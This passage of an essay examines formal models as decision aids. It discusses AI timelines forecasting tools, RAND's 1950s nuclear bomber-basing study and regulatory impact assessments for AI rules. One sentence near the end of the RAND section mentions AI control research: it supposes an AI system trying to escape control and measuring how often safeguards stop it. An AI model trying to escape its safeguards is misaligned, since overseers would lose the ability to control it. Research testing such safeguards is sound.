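| Good | 1.1% | 88% |
| Ambiguous | 90% | 2% |

The user had supplied every probability, so the mismatch came from the flowchart, its definition of a good outcome, or an inconsistency in the user's beliefs. The user suspected that the map left out some important paths, and meant to work out the difference later. The map was useful for exposing the mismatch, but anyone who looked only at the risk of extinction would have thought the user's estimates and the map's agreed. The map's maker had planned to let people compare their estimates with someone else's to help them find cruxes, but ran out of time and energy. Users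 can still share a link to their settings, and those who want different questions can copy and edit the code.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, objected to how much the AI Futures Model relied on time horizons, which are hard to define for tasks that take years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing a single parameter, how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, could move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa spent about 15 hours building an alternative model with eight parameters and no time horizon.

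Kwa's model estimates f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, so their labor accomplishes 1/(1 − f) times as much. That is twice as much when AI does half the tasks and 100 times as much when it does 99% of them. In the median simulation, AI reaches 99% in 2032. So a forecast of very powerful AI in the early 2030s did not depend on time horizons. Nobody could have learned this by moving the original sliders. Kwa's model is only a partial check because it kept the same kind of equation for how research improves software, and Kwa guessed most of the inputs.

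In August 2026 the AI Futures team added a menu that lets visitors base the forecast on time horizons, coding uplift or revenue, the three methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Visitors can now change one part of the model's structure, but only to options the team has built.

Readers still have to discuss other structural questions with the modelers. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the LessWrong copy of the announcement, Kwa asked why the model gives fixed shares of computing power to training and experiments instead of letting companies choose the best split. The model has no slider for that choice. One of the modelers replied that it was unclear what "best" should mean. A company that only wanted the strongest possible model by the end of the year would put all its computing power into experiments, then switch it all to training at some point.

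The best example of a shared model working as intended comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that used the *AI 2027* method with its own estimates. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's median date for the arrival of superhuman coders as January 2032, whereas the *AI 2027* forecasters' versions gave 2027 and 2028. Readers can compare the inputs to see where the two teams differ. But FutureSearch's overall forecast, which includes considerations outside the model, was November 2033, so the inputs don't explain all of the disagreement.

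A model with many sliders can also fit almost any opinion. If a tool multiplies five probabilities, and any value from 40% to 90% seems reasonable for each, the result can be anything from 1% to 59%. Somebody who already believes the risk is 5% or 50% can reach that number with reasonable settings, and may feel that the model has confirmed it. Users can guard against this by writing down their inputs before they look at the result, as Kokotajlo tried to do in August 2026, but this is harder on a page that recalculates the answer every time a slider moves.

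### Whose numbers appear first

When the AI Futures site opened in December 2025, it displayed results with Lifland's parameters. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror treated these results as Kokotajlo's view. In their January 2026 clarification, Lifland and colleagues said that a note at the top left of the page had identified the parameters as Lifland's, but they changed the default to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion. Some of the articles also exaggerated the change in the forecasters' views by comparing their 2025 mode (the year they considered most likely) with their new median.

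Readers of the group's own blog made similar mistakes. One described the update as a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and said that such a large change had reduced their trust in the forecasters. Another reader mentioned the same dates, and Kokotajlo replied that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029.

Changing the default makes journalists less likely to attribute Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo, but visitors still see one man's guesses first and may mistake them for the model's result. The *AI 2027* timelines forecast put three forecasts on one graph, which makes it clearer that the date depends on who chose the inputs. A site could also ask visitors for their own estimates before showing anyone else's.

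### What users learn

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what people learn from these AI tools, so the evidence is anecdotal. In the comments on the AI Futures Project blog, a physician praised the invitation to test parameters "instead of arguing from vibes", but didn't mention testing any. A partner at a venture fund wrote that many well-educated friends gave up on the group's work immediately because of the acronyms and unfamiliar terms. Another reader noticed that, because of rounding, the site showed 130 years for an input that the documentation gave as 125. That reader's main objection, made in words rather than through the model's parameters, was that METR tests AI systems with only basic supporting software.

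After trying the site and reading its explanation, Kwa still felt that he didn't have a good picture of the model. He felt he had a decent understanding only after talking to two of the modelers for about an hour. Kwa studies AI progress for a living, so most visitors probably won't understand the model by moving its sliders.

Researchers have studied climate simulators more carefully. In 2018, Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues published surveys of more than 2,000 people in eight countries who had taken part in World Climate, a role-play of United Nations negotiations. Participants entered their pledges into a simulator called C-ROADS and saw the projected warming. Afterward, they knew more about climate change and felt more urgency about it. But they had also spent hours negotiating with one another, so we can't tell from the surveys how much of the gain came from the simulator. People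 can also learn more about the real world from a climate simulator than from an AI forecasting site, because climate modelers can check parts of their simulators against measurements, while users of the forecasting site mainly learn what follows from its creators' assumptions.

Researchers could better test the AI tools by giving some people the adjustable site and others a static page with the same explanation and results. They could then ask both groups which inputs matter most and how changing one would affect the results. They could also pair people who disagree and see whether pairs using the adjustable site are quicker to find what their disagreement depends on.

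## A historical case: RAND's systems analysis and nuclear strategy

In the early 1950s, the US Air Force had to plan for a kind of war nobody had ever fought, in which both sides would use nuclear weapons. Economists, mathematicians and engineers at RAND, a research institute, helped by modeling air campaigns against the Soviet Union. Their method, systems analysis, compares whole military systems by cost and performance under stated conditions. A system includes everything needed for a job, such as bombers, crews, tankers and bases. *Military Systems Analysis* (Quade 1963) divides the work into four steps: formulating the problem, finding data, building a model and exploring its consequences, and interpreting the results. RAND's two best-known early studies differed most in how they formulated the problem.

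### The bomber that pilots didn't want

The mathematician Edwin Paxson led the earlier one, which RAND finished in 1950. According to *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove* (Szalai, 2014), a history that draws on Air Force records and interviews with RAND staff, Paxson's team asked which aircraft and bombs would do the most damage in an initial strike, given a fixed budget and a fixed amount of bomb material. The team considered more than 400,000 combinations and recommended a fairly slow turboprop plane. The Air Force wanted the B-52, a jet that weighed nearly twice as much and cost more. Paxson argued that the same money would buy more of the cheaper planes, and that large numbers would overwhelm Soviet defenses.

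This conclusion depended on counting only the damage from one strike. The model assigned no value to a plane that could return and fly again, or to a crew that survived. Many of the officers RAND briefed had been pilots in the Second World War. The model also left out the hydrogen bomb, which RAND knew was under development, and any Soviet attack on American bases.

One of its inputs, the engine costs that favored turboprops, was also in dispute. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the nuclear bombers as head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), questioned the costs, and the Air Force office that had supplied them then said they were wrong and that the real difference was much smaller. RAND's analysts kept their conclusion and suspected the office of changing the numbers to protect its own interests. A reader could see from the model how much engine costs mattered, but not which figures to believe.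 In September 1950 RAND issued a follow-up with three options, two of them using a jet, and the Air Force chose the jet.

The study had some benefits. After one briefing, LeMay conceded that a large fleet of slow planes might have some merit. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* also credits the project with helping to motivate dynamic programming, a mathematical technique for planning a sequence of decisions. But the Air Force had little use for the study's optimal solution because the problem it solved left out the crews.

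### Where to put the bombers

In 1951 the Air Force had $3.5 billion to spend on bases and planned to spend almost half of it abroad. It asked RAND where to build the overseas bases. Albert Wohlstetter, who took on the request, thought it was more important to ask what the bombers could still do after the Soviet Union attacked their bases.

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) started from the Air Force's plan for 1956. The plan's main force was about 1,600 B-47 bombers and reconnaissance planes, most of which would spend peacetime on 30 bases in the United States. A B-47 could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling, but the American bases were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from Soviet industry. When war began, the B-47s would therefore move to bases in places such as Britain and French Morocco.

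The team compared four alternatives. The bombers could fight from overseas bases near the Soviet Union or from overseas bases farther back. They could also fight from the United States, refueling either from tanker planes in the air or at overseas airfields on the way.

Refueling in the air was expensive because a long flight needed several tankers for each bomber. Compared with a B-47 force that did not refuel, a tanker-supported force cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 miles, five times as much at 4,200 and ten times as much at 5,200. Building and running a ground refueling stop added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a wing of bombers. For a campaign to destroy 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets, refueling in the air cost 3.2 times as much as refueling on the ground.

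The shortest routes for bombers from the United States approached the Soviet Union from the north, where it could concentrate its fighters. Refueling stops to the south would force the Soviets to spread their fighters out and let the bombers cross Soviet territory in darkness, when the fighters were less effective.

**A Soviet attack on the bases.** Wohlstetter and colleagues expected a single 40-kiloton bomb to destroy or seriously damage at least 80% of the aircraft exposed on most bases. Overseas crews would have too little warning to fly their planes away, and five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea. Bases in the United States were also in danger. With the defenses planned for 1956, a Soviet attack that aimed 120 bombs at SAC could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers. Adequate warning would keep the losses below 20%.

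If these figures held for all 1,600 aircraft, 240 to 400 would survive an attack without warning and at least 1,280 would survive one with warning. For 1,280 to survive without warning, the Air Force would have needed roughly three to five times as many planes.

**Paying for protection.** The team also calculated what would happen if the Air Force spent more on defending its overseas bases. Each bomber bought would cost 30% more, but each bomber that survived to fight would cost 35% less. The two figures are related by:

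Cost per surviving bomber = cost per bomber bought ÷ share that survives

The share of bombers that survived must have doubled, since 1.30/0.65 is 2. Someone who counted only the bombers bought would have called the extra spending a waste.

Finally, the team combined these effects to estimate what each system would cost if it had to destroy the same targets while under Soviet attack. It considered two attacks, a smaller one with 30 bombs and 200 bombers and a larger one with 120 bombs and 400 bombers.

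| System | Main extra expense | Cost of destroying the same targets |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Defenses, and bombers lost on the ground | Between the two US-based systems in the smaller attack; as high as air refueling in the larger one |
| Overseas bases farther back | Longer flights as well as bombers lost on the ground | Worst of the four |
| US bases, refueling in the air | Tankers | Much higher than refueling on the ground |
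| US bases, refueling at overseas stops | Many stops, with their own defenses | Lowest, and hardly affected by the size of the attack |

Refueling stops were safer than operating bases because bombers would spend only two or three hours on the ground near Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would have to guess which of the many stops they were using.

The poor result for the bases farther back is the study's best example of a finding people might not have guessed. Moving back would help against conventional bombs because the attacker could fly fewer raids, but one atomic bomb can destroy most of the planes on a base, so fewer raids are enough. The bases farther back were also still outside the American radar network, so this seemingly sensible compromise meant longer flights with almost the same danger.

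The team made some effort to be fair to the losing systems. It assumed that bombers based overseas could fly twice as many missions as those based at home, and the home-based force with ground refueling still destroyed targets faster for the same money. But for every system, the final comparison assumed that the American bases were well inside the radar network, although many real ones were too close to its edge. The recommended system would therefore have been safe only if the Air Force also fixed its warning problem, as the study urged.

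### Did the insight need a model?

The main argument is easy to state without a systems analysis. As the journalist Fred Kaplan pointed out in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), an airfield within easy reach of Soviet targets is also within easy reach of Soviet bombers. Another RAND strategist, Bernard Brodie, needed no systems analysis to tell an Air Force audience in April 1952 that he saw no reason to keep all of SAC's aircraft on something like 16 American airfields. Wohlstetter's own attention to surprise attack came partly from his wife Roberta, who was researching Pearl Harbor at RAND.

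Yet the Air Force had not acted on the argument. Its planners had what Epstein would call an implicit model, which assumed that the United States always struck first and so made bases close to the target look good. When the strategist Herman Kahn saw an early version of the basing study, he accused Wohlstetter of attacking a straw man. Wohlstetter replied that it was SAC's actual plan. The calculations showed how much the planners' assumption mattered and which remedies were worth their cost.

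They played little part in persuading people, however. Quade, who worked at RAND, recalled that Wohlstetter gave some ninety briefings and that "nobody ever asked him about the model." Officers could follow the logic from maps and charts. That is to the argument's credit, but it also means that hardly anyone outside the specialist reviews was checking the model, and letting others check it is supposed to be an advantage of writing a model down.

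### From the size of the force to what would be left

Wohlstetter (1958) generalized the finding about bases in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. He argued that a force deters an attack only if enough of it would survive to strike back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. A large force that can be destroyed on the ground may even invite an attack, because the side that strikes first gains so much. This argument challenged many people's assumption that neither superpower would attack once both had nuclear weapons.

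In his account, a country must be able to afford its force in peacetime, and the force must then survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses and destroy its targets. To use invented numbers, if 80% of the remaining force gets through each of the last five stages, about 33% of the original force destroys its targets. If only 20% survives the initial attack, the figure drops to 8%, however large the force was in peacetime.

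This changed what people counted but didn't determine how many weapons to buy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 article with the same title, accepted that what matters is the force left after an attack, and concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal." Someone else could accept the same test and prefer a few missiles on submarines, which are hard to find.

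The idea also outlasted the advice about bases. In February 1954, two months before the date on the full basing report, Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned colleagues in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that the defenses recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles. General Dale Smith made a related objection publicly in *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War* (1959). He accepted that missiles endangered overseas bases but pointed out that they also endangered bases in Kansas. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* carried Wohlstetter's reply that he considered overseas bases indispensable and had analyzed only one of their functions, supporting the deterrent force. His defense was fair, but the exchange shows how easily people can turn a result about one function into a slogan about bases in general.

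### How much the study changed

RAND's staff often called the basing study their greatest success, and RAND's director, Frank Collbohm, said it had saved the Air Force more than $1 billion. In *The RAND Corporation*, the political scientist Bruce Smith (1966) made it a central example of expert influence, tracing how the team simplified its analysis, briefed one Air Force office after another and then went over the heads of officers who were stalling. In November 1953 the acting chief of staff approved a decision that planners must take the vulnerability of bases into account, protect existing bases better and normally build new advanced bases for refueling.

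In Kaplan's less flattering later account, the Air Force put only a fraction of the recommendations into its plans, partly because the Soviet hydrogen bomb made some of the proposed protection look obsolete. LeMay still wanted long-range jets and tankers, although the study had found air refueling far more expensive. Szalai concludes from the archives that officers accepted the finding about vulnerability but that the study largely failed as policy advice.

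The Air Force had also started to change before the full report came out. In 1954, Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged that it had already adopted refueling stops for some medium bombers, and they called the original plan the "formerly programmed" system. Szalai takes this as a sign that the earlier briefings were having an effect, but an Air Force report had warned as early as February 1950 that bases in Britain might suffer their own Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter later said that advisers who want to change policy often have to hide their role and let officials take the credit. This is probably true, but it makes RAND's influence hard to verify, because a lack of evidence could mean either that RAND hid its role or that it had no influence.

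The study's most worrying effect was on LeMay's command, SAC. Its officers did not dispute that their bombers were vulnerable, but took this as a reason to make sure that the United States struck first. In the late 1950s, LeMay reportedly told a member of a government panel that if he saw Soviet planes preparing to attack, he would destroy them before they took off, and that this was his policy even if it wasn't the country's. Wohlstetter wanted a force that could wait because it would survive an attack. A general who accepted the finding but rejected this remedy had a stronger motive to attack during a crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

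### Values and enemies inside the calculations

The political scientist Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that supposedly scientific studies of deterrence relied heavily on political assumptions. In a passage that Szalai quotes, Green says RAND's work strengthened policymakers' intuitions about the enemy, and those intuitions then became the basis for more RAND work. The basing study fits this description in one respect, since it examined what the Soviet Union could do with 30 or 120 bombs but not why Soviet leaders would start a war. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) similarly argues that American analysts of the period misjudged the threat because they projected their own preferences onto Soviet leaders.

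Brodie raised the same problem from inside RAND. He doubted that Soviet leaders would attack without a political crisis first just because American bombers were vulnerable, and he thought that keeping SAC on constant alert would solve many of the problems the study listed. His objection affects how much a government should pay for protection, but it has little effect on the ranking of the four systems, since they all faced the same attack.

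Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on game theory, went further in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He thought strategists took the conflict for granted and calculated how to do well in it, without asking whether their preparations were making it worse. The choice of measure also hid moral judgments. The basing study's summary includes dollars, bombers and targets destroyed. The targets were industrial, so many were in cities, but the comparison leaves out the people living there. This omission wasn't mathematically necessary, since an analyst could have added a row for civilian deaths. But the cost comparison looked complete, so a general who received it had little reason to ask for that row.

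Critics also point to the "missile gap", the widespread belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. An aide to John F. Kennedy used Wohlstetter's essay in preparing speeches on the subject. In June 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September it had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the true number was lower still. Kennedy had already asked Congress for more American missiles. The inflated estimates made the problem look more urgent than it was, and a model can't correct the intelligence estimates that go into it. But these errors don't refute the case for a force that can survive an attack, which RAND's follow-up to the basing study made while assuming a weaker enemy than intelligence reports described.

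### From bombers to body counts

When Robert McNamara became defense secretary in 1961, he brought several RAND analysts to the Pentagon and made systems analysis part of how it chose weapons. The Vietnam War later damaged the method's reputation. The war had no clear front line, so commanders measured progress partly by the number of enemy dead. In a survey of Army generals who had commanded there, 61% of respondents said units often inflated the body counts. Even an accurate count would not have shown whether South Vietnam's government was gaining support.

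This was Paxson's mistake on a much larger scale, since the military was optimizing something it could count instead of what it wanted. But the Pentagon's systems analysts did not devise the strategy, and in 1967 they argued that it could not work because communist forces could limit their losses by choosing when to fight. So the war is better evidence against relying on a convenient measure than against analysis itself.

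RAND's analysts had warned about such mistakes. *Pitfalls of analysis* (RAND, 1959) advises analysts to keep reformulating the problem and to create new alternatives as well as eliminate existing ones, because the question matters more than the model. Quade's *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* (1966) separates pitfalls that come from the problem, such as choosing a measure of success and handling things nobody can quantify, from those that come from the analyst, such as bias and too little attention to the question. His *Analysis for Public Policy Decisions* (1972) adds that civilian policy needs a different approach from defense and suggests ways to proceed when a problem doesn't suit a quantitative model. Majone and Quade's *Beware the Pitfalls* (1980) is a short guide to common errors.

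These lists are sensible, but analysts can't apply them mechanically. Paxson knew he had to choose a measure of success, yet he chose a bad one, and an audience of pilots had to point this out.

### Kahn's degrees of disaster

Herman Kahn defended the kind of calculation many people found most offensive, which was estimating the deaths from a nuclear war. His table of possible outcomes for the United States in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) ranged from 2 million dead and economic recovery in a year to 160 million dead and recovery in a century. He called these outcomes tragic but distinguishable. He argued that people who treat every nuclear war as the end of the world will see no point in measures that would reduce the deaths from 80 million to 20 million.

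Kahn was right that these outcomes differ enormously, and the experiments on scope insensitivity suggest that people need help to feel the difference. But his recovery times were much less certain than they looked. They also left out a danger that nobody had calculated yet. In the early 1980s, scientists found that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause harvests to fail, possibly in countries that no bomb had hit. Kahn's table did not include the climate, so changing its numbers could not have revealed this danger.

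Kahn's critics worried instead that describing a survivable war would make leaders more willing to risk one. Kahn could reply that leaders who refuse to think about a war may blunder into it. A better casualty estimate could not settle the matter, because the two sides disagreed about how leaders would react to reading one.

### What one famous study can show

People still discuss the basing study because it succeeded, or at least because RAND remembered it as a success. Historians also remember Paxson's failure, but RAND produced many analyses that few people now read. The basing study shows that a formal model can expose a dangerous assumption in a plan for nuclear war, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens. The cost–benefit analyses that governments require for new rules are better evidence on that.

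The study also had better inputs than a model of AI catastrophe has. Pilots could measure a B-47's range by flying it, and the Air Force knew what bombers and runways cost. Weapons tests had shown what a 40-kiloton bomb does to buildings and vehicles, and engineers could work out warning times from the positions of radar stations. The number of Soviet bombs was uncertain, but the team could try several values and see that ground refueling was the best option with all of them.

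The full model was never tested, since the war didn't happen. *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, which uses military combat models as its main example, argues that a model may be adequate for some purposes even if its predictions are never tested. Ranking the four base systems was probably one of those purposes, because the differences in cost were large and the reasons for them were simple enough for officers to check against their own experience.

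Most importantly, the team didn't need to know the probability of a Soviet attack. It assumed an attack and asked which system would cope best, so colonels who disagreed about the likelihood of war could still agree on the ranking. An estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction is the kind of number that Wohlstetter and colleagues avoided needing. A closer parallel in AI safety would be to assume that an AI system is trying to escape control and measure how often each safeguard stops it. Researchers can run that experiment on existing systems, but a more capable system may behave differently and make the results obsolete, as missiles did to the bomber defenses of 1954.

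## Observation of required analysis: impact assessments and AI rules

RAND's analysts chose to build models, but US agencies have been required to analyze their major rules since 1981, when Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12291. It made agencies under the president's control compare the costs and benefits of each major rule. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which kept the requirement. Before adopting such a rule, an agency must write a regulatory impact analysis, an official account of the rule's expected costs, benefits and alternatives. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then reviews the rule. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) reports that OMB reviewed 600 rules in 2006, accepted 69% with changes and 27% without any, and took 56 days on average.

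OMB's instructions for these analyses, Circular A-4, set discount rates that matter a great deal for distant catastrophes. In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to use 3% and 7%, though they could add a lower rate for effects on future generations. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, a 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set a rate that started at 2% and fell to 1.1% for effects after the middle of the next century. OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

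For each major proposal, the European Commission writes an impact assessment that compares several options. Its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board gives an opinion on the draft, and if the opinion is negative, staff normally have to revise the draft and resubmit it.

### Does the requirement correct mistakes?

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, gave a psychological argument for the requirement in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000). Like Yudkowsky, he worries that people rely on examples they can easily recall. He adds that when an outcome is frightening enough, people pay little attention to how unlikely it is, and that they concentrate on one danger and overlook the new ones that a remedy creates. Sunstein thinks a required account of costs, benefits and alternatives gives officials the missing information. It should also reduce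 scope insensitivity, since the agency has to multiply by the number affected.

Officials do seem to need the help. In Hahn and Tetlock's data on 79 US rules, the cost per life saved ranged from $100,000, for childproof lighters, to more than $100 billion, for a 1991 rule on solid waste. Shifting money from the second kind of rule to the first would save far more lives. But the waste rule came ten years after Reagan's order, and the spread between the best and worst rules was wider after 1986 than before.

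In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling replied to defenders of cost–benefit analysis that no meaningful price exists for a life or a species, and that discounting makes harm to later generations look trivial. Agencies can usually count what companies will spend, but many benefits are hard to quantify and so are left out of the comparison, which biases it against protection. A Cato Institute article defending the method lists other criticisms from opponents, including that OMB's reviewers are biased against environmental rules and that the process mostly helps industry by delaying and weakening regulation.

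Both sides have used the removal of lead from gasoline as an example. The Reagan administration came into office wanting to scrap the limits on lead. Then, as the official in charge of reviewing the rule recalled, "a very fine piece of analysis persuaded everyone" that lead was much more harmful than they had thought. The final analysis estimated that a tighter limit would cost less than $2 billion and bring far larger benefits, mostly from lower blood pressure in adults. The administration tightened the limit. This is about as clear a case as exists of a formal model changing decision-makers' minds.

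Ackerman, Heinzerling and their colleague Rachel Massey answered that the same method would have failed in the early 1970s, when regulators first moved against lead and didn't have the data to put a value on the health benefits. Officials who regulate AI to prevent a catastrophe are more like the 1970s regulators, and they can't expect the equivalent of blood tests to arrive in time.

### How good the analyses are

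Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley checked 74 US analyses of environmental rules from three administrations against a list of 76 items. Andrea Renda did something similar for the European Commission's first 70 impact assessments. Hahn and Tetlock compare the two, with the warning that the studies used different scorers and standards:

| Share of analyses that give a best estimate of | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
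| Total costs | 65% | 19% |
| Total benefits | 22% | 13% |
| Net benefits | 12% | 13% |

Many benefits are hard to quantify, but that excuses only some of the gaps. Eleven US analyses gave no costs for some of the alternatives they considered, although the agency had already built the cost models. Two others estimated how many lives a rule would save but didn't multiply that number by the value of a life. Analyses also improved little with practice. The average one contained 30.0 of the 76 items up to 1990 and 30.5 afterward. A later review, *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, found somewhat better work, but its nine researchers still didn't rate the average analysis highly.

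It is harder to find out whether the analyses affect decisions. In 1997 Richard Morgenstern collected accounts of twelve environmental rules from economists who had worked on them. They reported that analysis had lowered the cost of all twelve and raised the benefits of five. They were judging their own work, and some added that analysis seldom changed how the agency framed the problem. It helped the agency decide how strict a rule should be, but often nobody asked whether a different kind of rule would be better. Scott Farrow studied 69 proposed rules from 1967 to 1991 and found that the rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than the adopted ones.

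Hahn and Tetlock find no good evidence of a large overall effect, but they still support the requirement because it is cheap. An analysis and its review cost about $720,000 per major rule, or $72 million a year for a hundred rules, and a single improvement on the scale of the lead decision would pay for many years of analyses. They also suspect that agencies drop some bad ideas because they know they would have to analyze them. This effect is plausible, but it is as hard to verify as RAND's behind-the-scenes influence on the Air Force, because a rule nobody proposed leaves no record.

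**Forecasts and results.** In 2000, Winston Harrington, Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 rules. Predicted total costs were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. Agencies were often roughly right about the cost of removing each unit of pollution, but they expected companies to remove more pollution than they did, so the predicted benefits were probably too high as well.

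OMB's review of 47 rules also found that agencies overestimated benefits much more often than they underestimated them. For a 1987 rule on formaldehyde in workplaces, the predicted benefits were at least ten times the actual benefits, and the predicted costs were twice the actual costs. The sample wasn't random, though, and Harrington later showed that adding or removing a few rules could reverse the conclusions. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, applied a stricter standard for checking a rule's actual effects and found only five usable cases, all from the agency that regulates car safety. Governments could check most of these forecasts but rarely do, which is a reason to doubt that required models of AI risk would improve through feedback.

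### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), published with the proposed AI Act, compares five options:

- **Option 1:** a voluntary labelling scheme
- **Option 2:** separate rules for particular sectors
- **Option 3:** mandatory requirements for high-risk AI in every sector
- **Option 3+:** the same, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI
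- **Option 4:** mandatory requirements for all AI

The Commission preferred option 3+ as a way to limit the risks at the lowest compliance cost. The comparison of options probably had little influence on this choice, because a Commission white paper from February 2020 had already suggested binding rules for high-risk AI and a voluntary scheme for the rest. The scrutiny board did affect the document. It gave the first draft a negative opinion in December 2020 and gave a positive one only after the draft was substantially revised.

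The assessment put the total cost of compliance by 2025 at €100 million to €500 million, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2–5% for verification. Most of the public argument was about a different estimate, that meeting every requirement would add about 17% to the cost of a typical high-risk system. This figure came from a study that the Commission had hired the think tank CEPS and two consultancies to carry out. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, point out that the Commission deliberately left some of the study's costs out of its assessment, so readers have to treat the two documents as separate sources.

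Many readers missed the limits on the 17% estimate of compliance costs. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* described it as a share of "total AI investment costs". The estimate covered only high-risk systems at companies that weren't already doing any of what the law would require. If a tenth of AI investment goes to high-risk systems, 17% of that tenth is 1.7% of the total.

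The Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) used the same study to produce an estimate that became the headline "Europe’s proposed A.I. law could cost its economy $36 billion". CEPS (2021) published a rebuttal saying its work didn't support the number.

Part of that dispute was a real disagreement about the baseline. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the person who made the higher estimate says he included quality management systems, which cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff answered that most AI companies already have such systems, so counting them would be misleading. He also said the debate depends on what share of AI the law will treat as high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, likewise argued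 that the definition of high-risk was far too broad for the assumed 10% share, and he asked for a substitute assessment.

So the assessment did help people find a crux that someone could look for evidence on. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 business AI systems, judging 18% to be high-risk and 40% unclear. If investment is spread evenly across systems, the 17% figure comes to about 3% of all AI investment, or about 10% if every unclear case is high-risk.

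The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that the CEPS study calculated only compliance costs, which leaves out the benefits. The Commission described the harms it wanted to prevent, mainly to safety and fundamental rights, but didn't estimate the value of preventing them or the risk of catastrophe. The 2021 proposal had no rules for the most capable general-purpose models, the ones most relevant to catastrophe. Parliament and the member states added those rules to the Act during negotiations, after ChatGPT came out, and the Commission didn't write a new impact assessment for them.

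### California's rules on automated decisions

California requires a detailed economic assessment of any rule with an impact of more than $50 million. The state's privacy agency had to write one for a package of rules covering cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments, and software that makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire. People could opt out of some of those decisions under the rules.

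The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) estimated that the package would cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, including $835 million for the rules on automated decisions, and an average of about $1 billion a year after that. It estimated that the benefits would start at $1.5 billion and reach $66 billion by 2036. These figures include only reduced cybercrime, because the agency found no reliable way to quantify other benefits.

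Economists at the California Department of Finance (2024) mostly accepted the assessment's method, but pointed out that it put a $6 billion gain in tax revenue at 0.3% of the total. That would mean California collects $2 trillion a year, but $6 billion is actually 2% to 3% of its revenue. The assessment also projected that statewide investment would rise by nearly 36% by 2036, with no explanation of why privacy rules would do this.

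Six weeks later, Genest and Williams (2024) found a likely source of the enormous benefits. They wrote *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* for the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that would have to pay for the rules. They found that the agency had divided the total percentage increase in past cybercrime losses by the number of years and compounded the result. For data breaches, this gave growth of 66% a year, although 30% a year is enough to reproduce the past increase. Over the 13 years from 2023 to 2036, losses would grow about 730-fold at 66% and 30-fold at 30%.

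With the growth rates corrected, reported business losses in 2036 fall from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. The agency had multiplied reported losses by five, assuming that victims report only a fifth of them, and expected its rules to prevent 12.6% of the total:

- **Agency's growth rates:** $105.2 billion × 5 × 12.6% = $66.3 billion
- **Corrected growth rates:** $9.2 billion × 5 × 12.6% = $5.8 billion

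The error is embarrassing, but $5.8 billion is still several times the yearly cost. Genest and Williams's conclusion that the rules would cause a large net loss therefore depends on their other objections. They say the factor of five comes from a finding about ransomware, which made up only 1% of losses. Without that factor, the benefit in 2036 is about $1.2 billion, close to the cost. The 12.6% came from an IBM report that compared companies on factors such as staff shortages and the complexity of their security systems, which the rules don't address. The dispute depends mainly on whether audits prevent cybercrime, and this is much easier to see in this short calculation than in the agency's long report.

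Privacy World's *The Future for California’s Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the agency's board told its staff to narrow the rules and look for ways to reduce their cost. The governor also pressed for changes. According to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), the next draft cut the estimated first-year cost by $2.25 billion, or 64%, and the cost of the automated-decision rules by 83%. Those rules now applied only when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in an important decision. IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation* says the draft also dropped the term "artificial intelligence" because the board wanted to leave that subject to the legislature. The state approved the final version in September 2025.

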